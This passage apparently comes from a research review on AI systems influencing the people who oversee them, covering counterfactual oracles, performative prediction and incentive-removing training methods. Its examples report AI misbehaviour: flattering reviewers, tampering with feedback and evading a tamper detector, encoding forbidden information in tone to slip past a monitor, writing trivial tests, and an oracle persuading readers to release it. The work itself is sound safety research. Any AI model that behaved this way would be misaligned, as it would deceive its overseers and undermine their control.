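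Now suppose she takes an honest lesson from the AI and comes to favour strict testing. She would score the test at 6, but the AI still uses −0.4 and skips it, as if she had never learned anything. Carroll and colleagues describe this as giving up on an AI that helps people improve on their natural course, which would be most of the job for a tutor or a therapist's assistant.

Even this objective can lead to influence, because the preferences a person would have without the AI may favor it. Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI, so the AI scores poetry by that ambition at every step and pushes him into poetry.

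The constrained objective closes this gap by forbidding every policy that counts as influence relative to the null policy. The AI then maximises the real-time reward among the remaining policies. This works well for an AI whose task has little to do with anyone's views. For example, an AI that schedules the company's servers could save money in many ways without affecting how the reviewer thinks about testing.

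For an AI that informs people, the constraint's effect depends on what θ includes. If θ includes the reviewer's beliefs, the constraint again forbids all influence, and only uninformative reports satisfy it. If θ covers only her standards, the AI can report faults but must not teach her anything that would change those standards. Like Harms's formulas, the constraint would also stop the AI from protecting her against the vendor's salesman.

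### When every self has a veto

The all-selves rule accepts that some influence is good. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if

expected total by R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total by R_θ under the null policy, for every reachable θ.

A reachable θ is a cognitive state the person could enter under some policy. Among the policies that pass, the AI has to choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. The full objective is called ParetoUD.

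The rule has precedents in the debate over nudging. As Carroll and colleagues recount, the philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that she is better off. Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, objected that the nudge might have produced her approval, and proposed that she should approve both before and after. Bob's case passes Paul and Sunstein's test, because the believer is delighted, but fails Pettigrew's. The all-selves rule extends Pettigrew's idea from a single nudge to any series of actions.

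In one example, the rule allows a great deal of influence. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can talk Taylor into either career or do nothing. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the rule permits either kind of persuasion. The rule gives no basis for choosing between them, so an arbitrary tie-break would settle Taylor's career. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods for dividing gains fairly among people might help with the choice.

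In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. Compared with doing nothing, each time the AI shows him a theory, the total rises by 200 on the believer's scores but falls by 110 on ordinary Bob's. Ordinary Bob therefore vetoes showing him even one theory, or taking even a small chance of doing so. Derek's later self vetoes the push into poetry in the same way.

The reviewer's case shows when the selves she might become can agree. Suppose she keeps approving changes by her present threshold, while those selves score the results. If she knows the AI is always silent, she approves nothing, which every self scores as zero. With the careful AI, she approves 63 sound changes and 6 faulty ones.

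- A self who thinks one fault cancels out 4 sound changes scores this at 63 − 24 = 39.
- A self who thinks one fault cancels out 9 sound changes scores it at 63 − 54 = 9.
- A self who thinks one fault cancels out 19 sound changes scores it at 63 − 114 = −51, and vetoes it.

The careful AI passes as long as none of the selves she could become thinks a fault cancels out more than 10.5 sound changes. A flawless AI would score 70 with all three selves. Better reports can therefore satisfy selves who disagree about how bad a fault is, but not selves who want opposite things, as Bob's do.

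The veto also extends to selves who will never exist, because the rule counts the preferences of every self the person could become under any policy, including policies the AI will not follow. If the AI could convince the reviewer that all reports waste her time, the self it could create would prefer silence to even flawless reports, so the rule would forbid the AI from giving them to the real reviewer. A more persuasive AI could create more such selves, so the rule would leave it fewer options. A designer worried about persuasive systems might welcome these limits, but they also apply to honest reports.

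Inaction always passes this test, because it is the baseline for comparison and no version of the overseer can rate the baseline below itself. But inaction can still do harm, for example when a reviewer mistakes an AI that is always silent for a careful one. Where inaction is hard to define, Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence.

They conclude that designers can either build systems that act only when the benefit is unambiguous, and risk favouring inaction, or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk getting it wrong. Where no useful action passes the all-selves rule, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. Their small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

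### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula based on the scores alone could always give the right answer. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once she has exercised, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, even for days when she is tired.

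These scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but an objective based only on the scores has to treat them alike. The all-selves rule leaves Diana inactive, and the real-time reward gets her moving for the same reason it converts Bob.

One could reply that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model is incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever elicit everything relevant and express it in scores. Their argument is strong against formulas but weaker against an AI that has a description of each case as well as its scores. Such an AI could learn from people's judgements about many cases that persuading someone with falsehoods differs from encouraging exercise. Its designers would then be relying on those people's views about which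 influence is acceptable.

Later work has mostly agreed that the scores are not enough. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral judgements, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may do better to ignore. If someone's answers changed because she stopped weighing all the information in front of her, the AI should perhaps keep to her earlier answers. If the later answers reflect better-formed preferences, it should follow those. To tell the two cases apart, the designers need to know what caused the change.

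*Constructive Alignment* suggests that a person has several layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to her identity, and abstract values. This gives a reason to side with the energetic Diana if exercise is one of her lasting commitments and rest only a passing want. But someone has to decide which layer takes priority, and a person who always puts her commitments first may never rest.

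The same work proposes that designers govern how preferences develop, instead of trying to satisfy them at one moment. The development should be coherent, rest on good information, leave people more capable, and stay within limits that exclude manipulation. People should also endorse it on reflection. These conditions fit Diana better than Bob, which is a point in their favour. The condition about manipulation, though, assumes that designers already know which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

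*Constructive Alignment* also cites evidence that casts doubt on the scores. In a classic experiment, more people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. People also express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If designers ask each of the reviewer's selves to score the AI's policy, the form of the question will affect the answers, so the test for acceptable influence will itself influence her.

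### Does the AI need to know her true values?

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong argues that any test of this kind leads to the much harder problem of working out a person's true values. He doubts that designers could list every forbidden method of influence, so he thinks they have to judge influence by its outcome, comparing what the person has come to do, believe or value with some idealised version of what she should have come to. The AI has to work out her true values to know that ideal, and Armstrong asks why an AI that knew them shouldn't pursue them directly.

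He allows some exceptions. The AI might need only a range of acceptable outcomes, or it might know how her values depend on some fact without knowing the fact. For example, before anyone opens a certain safe, it could establish that she should value whatever is inside. He still thinks the AI would have to do almost all the work of establishing her values.

Carroll and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone could do this work. They treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her current judgements. To learn her true values, if they exist, designers would need either a method that corrects for every bias in what she says or a way to put her in a condition where she has no biases. Against the first, they cite work by Christiano and by Armstrong himself, which they take to show that learning people's biases is impossible in general. Against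 the second, they note that the philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed an ideal observer as the standard for moral judgements, thought that such an observer would have to know everything.

Identifying a person's values correctly would not be enough to make it safe for an AI to pursue them directly. Even if Derek's ambition really is his deepest value, an AI that maximises it still leaves him miserable and wishing he had never become a poet.

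The all-selves rule is a partial exception to Armstrong's claim. It judges influence by outcomes, but it does not require knowing anyone's true values, only that the selves agree a policy is no worse than inaction. The AI can help Taylor without knowing whether Taylor is really a cook or a teacher. Armstrong's argument applies when the selves disagree and the AI has to act anyway. The billionaire who wants to learn about charities is an example, because a lesson that would please one of his future selves might dismay another.

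Carroll and colleagues counter both Armstrong and their own results by pointing out that people generally help each other in acceptable ways without any theory of how to treat people whose preferences change. Teachers change what their pupils want, and a good friend might nudge Diana off the couch. *Constructive Alignment* adds that institutions deliberately change what people want, as when public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. Voting is similarly reassuring. Mathematicians have proved that no way of combining people's preferences satisfies every reasonable requirement, yet people still hold elections that most of them accept.

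A reply to Armstrong's post describes what such help might look like. The commenter thinks it is acceptable for the valet to steer the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not because such charities are easier for the valet to assess. Ideally, the valet would describe every approach that might persuade the billionaire and ask which one he would endorse. Asking beforehand avoids relying on the judgement of someone the valet has already influenced. However, the valet still decides how to describe each approach, and the billionaire may have no view about which he would endorse.

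The comparison with human helpers is only partly reassuring. A friend who misjudges Diana affects one person, and her other friends may notice, but an AI trainer with the same mistaken idea of what tired people need would push all its users in the same direction. Carroll and colleagues also assume an AI designed only for its user's benefit, and they warn that companies will build real systems under commercial pressures that often work against that goal.

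## Scoring answers as if nobody had read them

The objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared all score an AI on what happens after it acts on a person. Designers can instead score only answers that nobody has read. They occasionally hide an answer, check it later against what happened, and reward the AI only for those hidden answers. The AI's other answers still influence the people who read them, but it gets no reward for that influence.

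### Only hidden answers earn a reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this design for oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question that a machine can check later, such as what a company's profit will be next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer, *o*.
3. A random event, with a small probability, hides the answer.
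4. If the event occurs, nobody ever reads *o*. An automated system waits for the true value, F, and scores *o* against it.
5. If the event does not occur, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

Let I be 1 when the random event E hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is

I × S(F, *o*),

where S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting what it really expects. A simple one is −(F − *o*)². Because the score counts only when E occurs, the oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have given E. Nobody has read *o* in that case, so *o* cannot affect F, and the oracle can raise its score only by predicting better.

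Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which one of the oracle's possible answers would persuade its readers to release it, and release would bring the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would choose that answer. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to, because an answer that people read always earns zero, and a hidden answer persuades nobody and loses points if it is wrong. Any other constant would work as well as zero, since the oracle would still have no reason to prefer one reaction to another.

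This argument holds only if the oracle cares solely about its reward for the current question and cannot tamper with the random event or the automated checker. Even then, the design removes an incentive to influence readers, but the answers still affect them, and the oracle could still have an aim it acquired in earlier training.

### A forecast that prevents a failure

Suppose a software team asks the oracle how likely its next release is to fail. When the team reads no forecast, 30% of such releases fail. In the hidden cases, a forecast of 30% has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 10% and 0.57 for one of 90%. The oracle therefore answers 30%. The team reads this, finds and repairs the fault, and the chance of failure falls to 10%.

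The forecast was right about what would happen if nobody read it, but it still influenced the people who did. It also looks too high afterwards. Out of 100 releases with a published 30% forecast of failure, only 10 fail, so an auditor would think the oracle exaggerates unless she looked only at the cases where the forecast was hidden. For warnings, this is a good outcome because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want the predictions to help prevent them.

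An oracle scored on the answers people read would behave differently. Suppose the software fails 30% of the time without the repair and 10% of the time with it, and the team makes the repair only if the forecast is at least 20%. A forecast of 30% then has an average squared error of 0.13, and a forecast of 20% has 0.10, the lowest available. The oracle would answer 20%, the lowest forecast that leads the team to make the repair, even though that number is wrong with or without the repair.

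Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecast was hidden. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the forecast was 6. They trained a small neural network only on the hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast. The test shows that training can produce the intended answers, but it included no reader whom the network could have manipulated.

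### Forecasts that stay true once read

The designers could ask for a forecast that is still true after people read it. For the company that would have earned 6, this forecast is 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. For the release, suppose the team does more repairs when the forecast is higher, so that the failure rate falls steadily from 30% at a forecast of 0% to 10% at a forecast of 30%. A forecast of 18% leads to a failure rate of 18%.

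This forecast is accurate, but after reading "18%", the team does fewer repairs than after reading "30%", and 18 releases in 100 fail instead of 10. The team is better off with the inaccurate forecast of 30%, unless the extra repairs cost more than the failures they prevent.

Social scientists have long asked whether such forecasts exist. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, since an authoritative forecast changes the activity it describes. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) traces that term to the sociologist Robert Merton, who used it in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers switch to it until it is busy.

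Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind. Both papers concluded that a public forecast can, in principle, change events and still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a simple version of the argument in *Performative Prediction*.

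Let *p* be the published forecast and R(*p*) the outcome after people have read it, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of R. Since R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, the difference R(*p*) − *p* is zero or positive at *p* = 0 and zero or negative at *p* = 1. If R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1. Simon pictured this as a pencil line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, which has to cross the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

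The proof requires outcomes within a fixed range and a continuous response. It shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find one, which generally requires knowing how people will react. Continuity is the more doubtful condition. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's view that social reactions rarely meet it. Many people act on thresholds, like the team that repairs its release when the forecast failure rate is 20% or higher. Any forecast below 20% leads to a 30% failure rate, and any other forecast leads to 10%, so no forecast comes true.

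Economists have disagreed about how often the result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most cases where predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction is possible in principle.

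*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that even without continuity, however abruptly people react, forecasters can always find randomised predictions that match outcomes on average. It also gives an efficient way to learn these predictions from data. For the team with the threshold, the oracle could publish 20% half the time and a number just under 20% the other half. Repaired releases would fail 10% of the time and unrepaired ones 30%, so the average would be 20%, matching the forecasts. But the team would then be choosing which half of its releases to repair essentially at random.

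Perdomo shows that such forecasts can be as bad as possible. In one example, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less often if it is higher. The randomised forecaster stays close to 50% and has a squared error of about 0.25. A forecaster who announced 0% or 100% would have an error of only 0.01, because the outcome would match the forecast 99% of the time.

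### A bank run with three true forecasts

Continuity guarantees at least one fixed point, but there can be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run after a forecast *p* is

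*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance that the bank will fail would each be accurate if published. If the newspaper publishes 10%, the bank will probably survive, and if it publishes 90%, the bank will probably fail. Both forecasts are honest and accurate, so whoever chooses between them cannot do so on accuracy, and their choice makes the bank's failure likely or unlikely.

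Scoring the published forecasts makes this worse. By squared error, forecasts of 10% and 90% do equally well, at 0.09, and 60% does worse, at 0.24. A forecast of 100% does best, at 0.054, and makes the probability of a run 94.6%. An AI trained on this score would announce that a run is certain, because that forecast makes events easiest to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never comes true, and errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. If the forecast's influence is bounded, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a true one, but only for questions with two possible outcomes.

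Researchers now study such cases as performative prediction, a term for any prediction that can change reality, especially the part it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring, where customers change their finances to suit the model until it no longer works. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a predictor can reduce its error. It can learn, by fitting the world as it is, or steer, by moving the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict, as the AI does when it announces that a bank run is certain.

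Some training methods give the AI no reward for steering the outcome. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, examines one that adjusts the forecast while treating the outcome as if the forecast had not affected it. Another method repeatedly retrains the predictor on the results of its last forecasts. In the bank example, if the newspaper first publishes a 30% risk of failure, the actual risk becomes about 25%. The newspaper publishes that figure next, and its forecasts keep falling towards 10%. If it starts at 75%, they rise towards 90%. The starting forecast therefore decides whether the bank ends up likely to fail, even though the AI gets no reward for ruining it. The forecasts can settle at only one value if outcomes always move by less than the forecast does, as with the companies' profits, which rise by 0.6 for each extra 1 in the forecast.

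A fixed forecast can also seem to improve over time as people adapt to it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two over five rounds. For each person, an "AI" predicted the same choice in every round. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people predicted to take both boxes increasingly did so. The rise may partly reflect people learning that this choice paid more.

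If several forecasts would each come true once published, someone has to choose one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) would leave the choice to explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the safer forecast. Choosing a forecast this way still means choosing how to influence its readers. A counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. If the risk of a run is 20% when nobody reads a forecast, it answers 20%. Publishing that answer lowers the risk to about 16%, but the oracle did not select it for that effect.

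### Where hiding answers stops working

An AI can influence people who haven't read its answer, because they know the answer exists. In another of Naito and Shirado's experiments, participants could take a box holding either $3 or nothing, with or without a second box that always held $1. Of 100 people told that an AI's prediction had determined the first box's contents, 41 left the certain dollar behind, compared with 26 of 100 told that a random wheel had. None of them had seen the prediction. It affected their payment, though, so they had more reason to think about it than the software team has to think about a hidden forecast. The team also can't learn anything about the release from a forecast being hidden at random, as it could from an AI's silence when it finds no fault. But a team that knows it won't see the forecast may test more carefully, and the oracle would then be predicting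 the failure rate of an unusually careful team.

Many questions also have no useful answer when answers are scored only on cases where nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer helps only if doctors still test the treatment when the system hides the answer. Likewise, if the team asks which of three repairs would be best, someone has to try a repair in the hidden cases without knowing what the oracle recommended. And if the oracle estimates that 30% of releases fail, the team can't tell from that how many will fail after they read the estimate and act on it.

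For questions like these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People read the answer, act on it, and then score it. For example, to choose a research project, they could fund the one the oracle names and another picked at random, and reward the oracle for the difference in results. The short list limits how much the oracle can influence its readers, but the oracle still has an incentive to influence them within that limit. The method is least suitable when naming an unlikely outcome would make it likely.

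The counterfactual design is also hard to apply to conversation, because it ends the episode before anyone reads the answer, whereas in a conversation the person reads each answer before asking the next question. The designers could score each reply separately, as long as the AI did not care about later ones. If it did, it could use one reply to prompt an easier question, or spread a harmful message over several replies that each look safe. In the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant doubts that adding hidden answers to other AI designs would make them safer overall or reduce their incentive to manipulate.

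An automated system also has to be able to check the answer. It can record whether a release failed, but it cannot easily check whether the code is well designed or whether the reviewer should care more about security. If a person reads the answer to judge it, the AI again has a reason to persuade that person. Even for checkable questions, the team must not ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's forecast.

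Hiding forecasts also leads to more failures, and the oracle learns only from the hidden cases. Suppose the team makes 1,000 releases and the system hides 10% of the forecasts. The oracle gets 100 scored answers, and 30 of those 100 releases fail instead of 10. If the system hides only 1%, there are just 2 extra failures, but only 10 scored answers. Either way, there is one extra failure for every five scored answers, and there would be more if the forecasts were more useful. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a related trade-off between changing the world by predicting it and learning from it.

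Two proposals avoid hiding real answers. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, answers are hidden only in the world model the AI uses to choose them, so people can read every answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI that estimates probabilities to suppose that its output will be deleted immediately. Both methods depend on the AI's model of a world nobody observes. If the supposition contradicts the AI's training data, any probability could look valid. The 2025 proposal therefore adds a second copy of the AI, which judges whether showing people the answer might cause harm but does not change the answer.

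## Removing the motive to influence instead of the influence

The counterfactual oracle changes what its readers do, but this doesn't improve its score, because it is scored only on answers hidden from them. Other researchers have tried to give the same property to AI systems that do more than forecast. They accept that an AI will influence its overseers, and design the scoring so that this influence doesn't raise the AI's score.

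### Paths to the score

A causal influence diagram shows whether influence pays. It consists of arrows from causes to effects, and includes the AI's action and its score. Suppose the reviewer's AI earns points for accurate reports, as later tests of the code measure them, and for the trust she places in it:

- report → accuracy in later tests → score
- report → reviewer's state → score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a definition from earlier work by Everitt and others. An AI has an incentive to control something if being able to set that thing directly would change its best possible score. A diagram with one decision allows this incentive exactly when arrows lead from the action, through that thing, to the score. The reviewer's trust lies on such a path, but her opinion of the office coffee doesn't, so the AI gains nothing by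 changing that opinion.

Suppose an AI earns up to 6 points for the accuracy of its report and up to 4 for its overseer's trust. After an empty report, her trust is 50%. A plain report that is 80% accurate raises her trust to 55% and earns 4.8 + 2.2 = 7.0 points. A flattering report that is only 60% accurate raises her trust to 90% and earns 3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2 points, so the AI flatters her.

Designers can stop awarding points for trust, but trust will still raise the score if the score also counts the features the company releases, because a trusting reviewer approves more changes and more features go out. They can remove the arrow from the report to her state only in the calculation of the score, because if they removed the influence itself, she would learn nothing from the report.

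### Leaving one path out of the calculation

Farquhar and colleagues do this with a path-specific objective. They score each action as if the overseer's state were what it would have been under some default action:

score of *a* = U(*a*, overseer's state under the default action),

where U is the ordinary score. If the default is an empty report, the AI's score uses 50% trust whatever it writes. The plain report then earns 4.8 + 2 = 6.8 points and the flattering one 3.6 + 2 = 5.6, so the AI sends the plain report. Her trust still rises to 55%, but the AI earns nothing for that. It loses nothing either, which distinguishes this design from a penalty on influence and gives the AI no reason to talk her out of an honest lesson afterwards.

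In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in to get the 10 points. An agent whose score assumes that the person is still on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person is already in the river, even if the agent knocked them in by accident, this second agent takes the short path.

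The calculation requires a situation that nobody can observe, in which the report the reviewer read has its other effects but she is as she would have been without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot measure such effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

### Learning what the overseer wants without choosing the answer

Some AI systems have no fixed score and learn what people want while they act, so they can affect what they learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the danger with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. A child who wants to be a banker gets 10 points for going into banking, and a child who wants to be a doctor gets 1 point for going into medicine.

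| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

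A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy changes the reward function it should expect to end up with. In the table's riggable case, the child asks the mother and so picks its own goal. A process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that its actions do not alter:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history).

Here R is a reward function and the sum is over the worlds the agent might be in. When the parents agree, the child only learns which world it lives in by asking. When they answer independently, the odds of each answer are the same whichever parent the child asks, but in half of the possible worlds the parents disagree, and the choice of parent determines the career.

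Keeping the odds constant is therefore a weak safeguard, as it was when an auditor tracked only the reviewer's average belief. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a chess player who is assigned a colour by coin toss and earns a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the player may swap the two goals, so that losing earns the point instead. Swapping leaves the chance of being rewarded for a white win at one half, but the player will still swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

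An agent can also rig what it learns by not asking. In one of their simulations, both parents would say doctor if asked, and the agent had learned this from experience. It never asked, because without an answer its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, which made the money worth 4.9 points. Asking would have committed it to the doctor goal, worth at most 1. Judged by the doctor goal alone, it scored −0.1. An AI that learns its standards from the reviewer could have the same reason to avoid asking her a question she would answer strictly.

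Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate how they repair such learning processes. If people tell an AI to maximise whatever reward someone will write in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. If they tell it to maximise what someone would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the message. In general, designers pick a default policy, and the agent pursues the goal it would have learned by following that policy. In the simulation, the repaired agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

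### Rating a report the AI did not send

An AI that learns from ratings can take one action and be rated on another. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the AI draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose the reviewer's true opinion of plain reports is 6 and of flattering ones 4, but receiving a flattering report puts her in a good mood and adds 5 to any rating she gives. If she rates the report she has just received, a flattering one gets 9 and a plain one gets 6. Now suppose the AI sends each kind half the time and asks her to rate a kind chosen independently of the one it sent. Her good mood then adds 2.5 on average to both ratings, so plain reports get 8.5 and flattering ones 6.5, the same 2-point gap as in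 her true opinion.

The proof generalises this. Her rating of a report *k* is δ(*k*) + *c*, where δ is her true opinion and *c* is the distortion caused by what the AI actually did. Because the AI chooses *k* independently, *c* has the same average for every *k*, so the distortion does not favour any report over another.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move. An agent with ordinary training tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. Adding a detector that penalised tampering did not help, because the agent learned to shift the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. One version trained with approval ratings on the action it had just taken tampered in 18% of episodes. Decoupling lowered this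 to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose feedback was out of reach. In a second version, decoupling lowered the rate from 26% to 12%. The approval came from a trained network, so the agent had no human rater to influence.

The method assumes the distortion is the same whatever the overseer is rating. Uesato and colleagues call this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions specifically raise their own ratings. Flattery may well be one of them. If a flattering report adds 5 only to her ratings of flattering reports, and the AI sends them a fraction *p* of the time, their average rating is 4 + 5*p*, which exceeds the 6 for plain reports once *p* is above 40%. An AI that flatters half the time would learn to flatter more, while one that starts below 40% would learn to stop.

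Messages raise a further difficulty. A reviewer can rate a plan to move a block before the agent moves it, but she has to read a report to rate it, and by then it has influenced her.

### Looking one step ahead

Even without decoupling, Uesato and colleagues' approval-trained agents, which chose each action only for its immediate approval, tampered less than the ordinary agent. They threw the blocks when they came across them but did not go looking for them. With a short planning horizon, an overseer's later states do not affect the score an AI is trying to raise, so it has no reason to win her over now to get better ratings next month.

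Shortening an AI's planning horizon does not remove influence that is rewarded immediately, as Carroll and colleagues show with clickbait. Suppose the AI earns 5 points for showing a trusting reader ordinary news and 8 for showing her clickbait. Clickbait disillusions her, and after that ordinary news earns 1 and clickbait 3. An AI that looks one article ahead chooses clickbait every time. One that looks two ahead would get 8 + 3 = 11 by starting with clickbait and 5 + 8 = 13 by showing news first and clickbait second, so it starts with news. If it plans afresh after each article, it makes the same choice every time and never shows clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

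They conclude that shortening the horizon can rule out influence that takes many steps and make slow influence not worthwhile, as with Bob, whose conversion is worthwhile only from the third step. But it can also keep the AI from accounting for long-term drawbacks that would have deterred it.

A short horizon has another drawback, which is that the AI learns nothing about what its actions lead to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put the foresight into the rating instead. At each step, the AI picks the action with the highest

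immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's own estimate of how much the action will help later. She must give it without seeing the outcome. The AI then has a reason to make plans that look good to her, and no reason to prepare the ground for a later step in ways she would not understand.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well even though its code was bad. With one-step training on the same ratings, it scored lower, but its code did better on tests it had not written.

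Another experiment is closer to the reviewer's situation. A model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow did so only 70% of the time, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training, but not one-step training, led the model to convey nationality without mentioning it. The model described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to decide.

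The researchers then tried to improve the approval by basing it on results. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide, and rated the summary by how good the decision was. The writing model soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, this time to influence the copy rather than itself, because its score again depended on how the summary affected its reader. An overseer who rates reports by how her own decisions turned out could create the same incentive, even if she does so for the sensible reason that she wants useful reports.

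Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the AI's incentive to control later states and ratings but leaves its incentive to control the present rating, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. They say the method does not prevent sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It may also make the AI less capable, because an overseer will not approve a brilliant move that she cannot understand. In 2025 they advised against using it on the AI systems of the time.

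### What the default brings with it

All four methods have to fill the gap left by the missing path, and they fill it with a supposition about the overseer.

| Method | What designers have to suppose | What comes in with it |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objectives | Her state under a default action or policy | The default's view of what she should want |
| Uninfluenceable learning | What the AI would have learned under a default policy | The authority of whomever the default consults |
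| Decoupled approval | Her rating of an action the AI did not take | Whatever the AI's usual behaviour has already done to her |
| One-step training with approval | Her forecast of what an action will lead to | Her blind spots |

For path-specific objectives, the choice of default can reverse a decision. Suppose an honest lesson has raised the chance that the reviewer favours stricter testing from 20% to 50%, and her slow security test is worth the same 6 points if she favours it and −2 if she does not. With constant silence as the default, the AI skips the test, as it did under the closely related natural shifts reward. With her present state as the default, the test scores 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the AI runs it. This default takes account of what she has learned, but it would equally take account of carelessness that the AI had caused by accident. The ice-cream agent takes the short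 path for the same reason.

In the simulations by Armstrong and colleagues, the mother's answer was correct by definition because the default policy was to walk to her. When the parents' answers were independent, the unrepaired agent asked the father because he was nearer. It averaged 2.45 points by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for the repaired agent. If the default had been to ask the father, the unrepaired agent would have been right.

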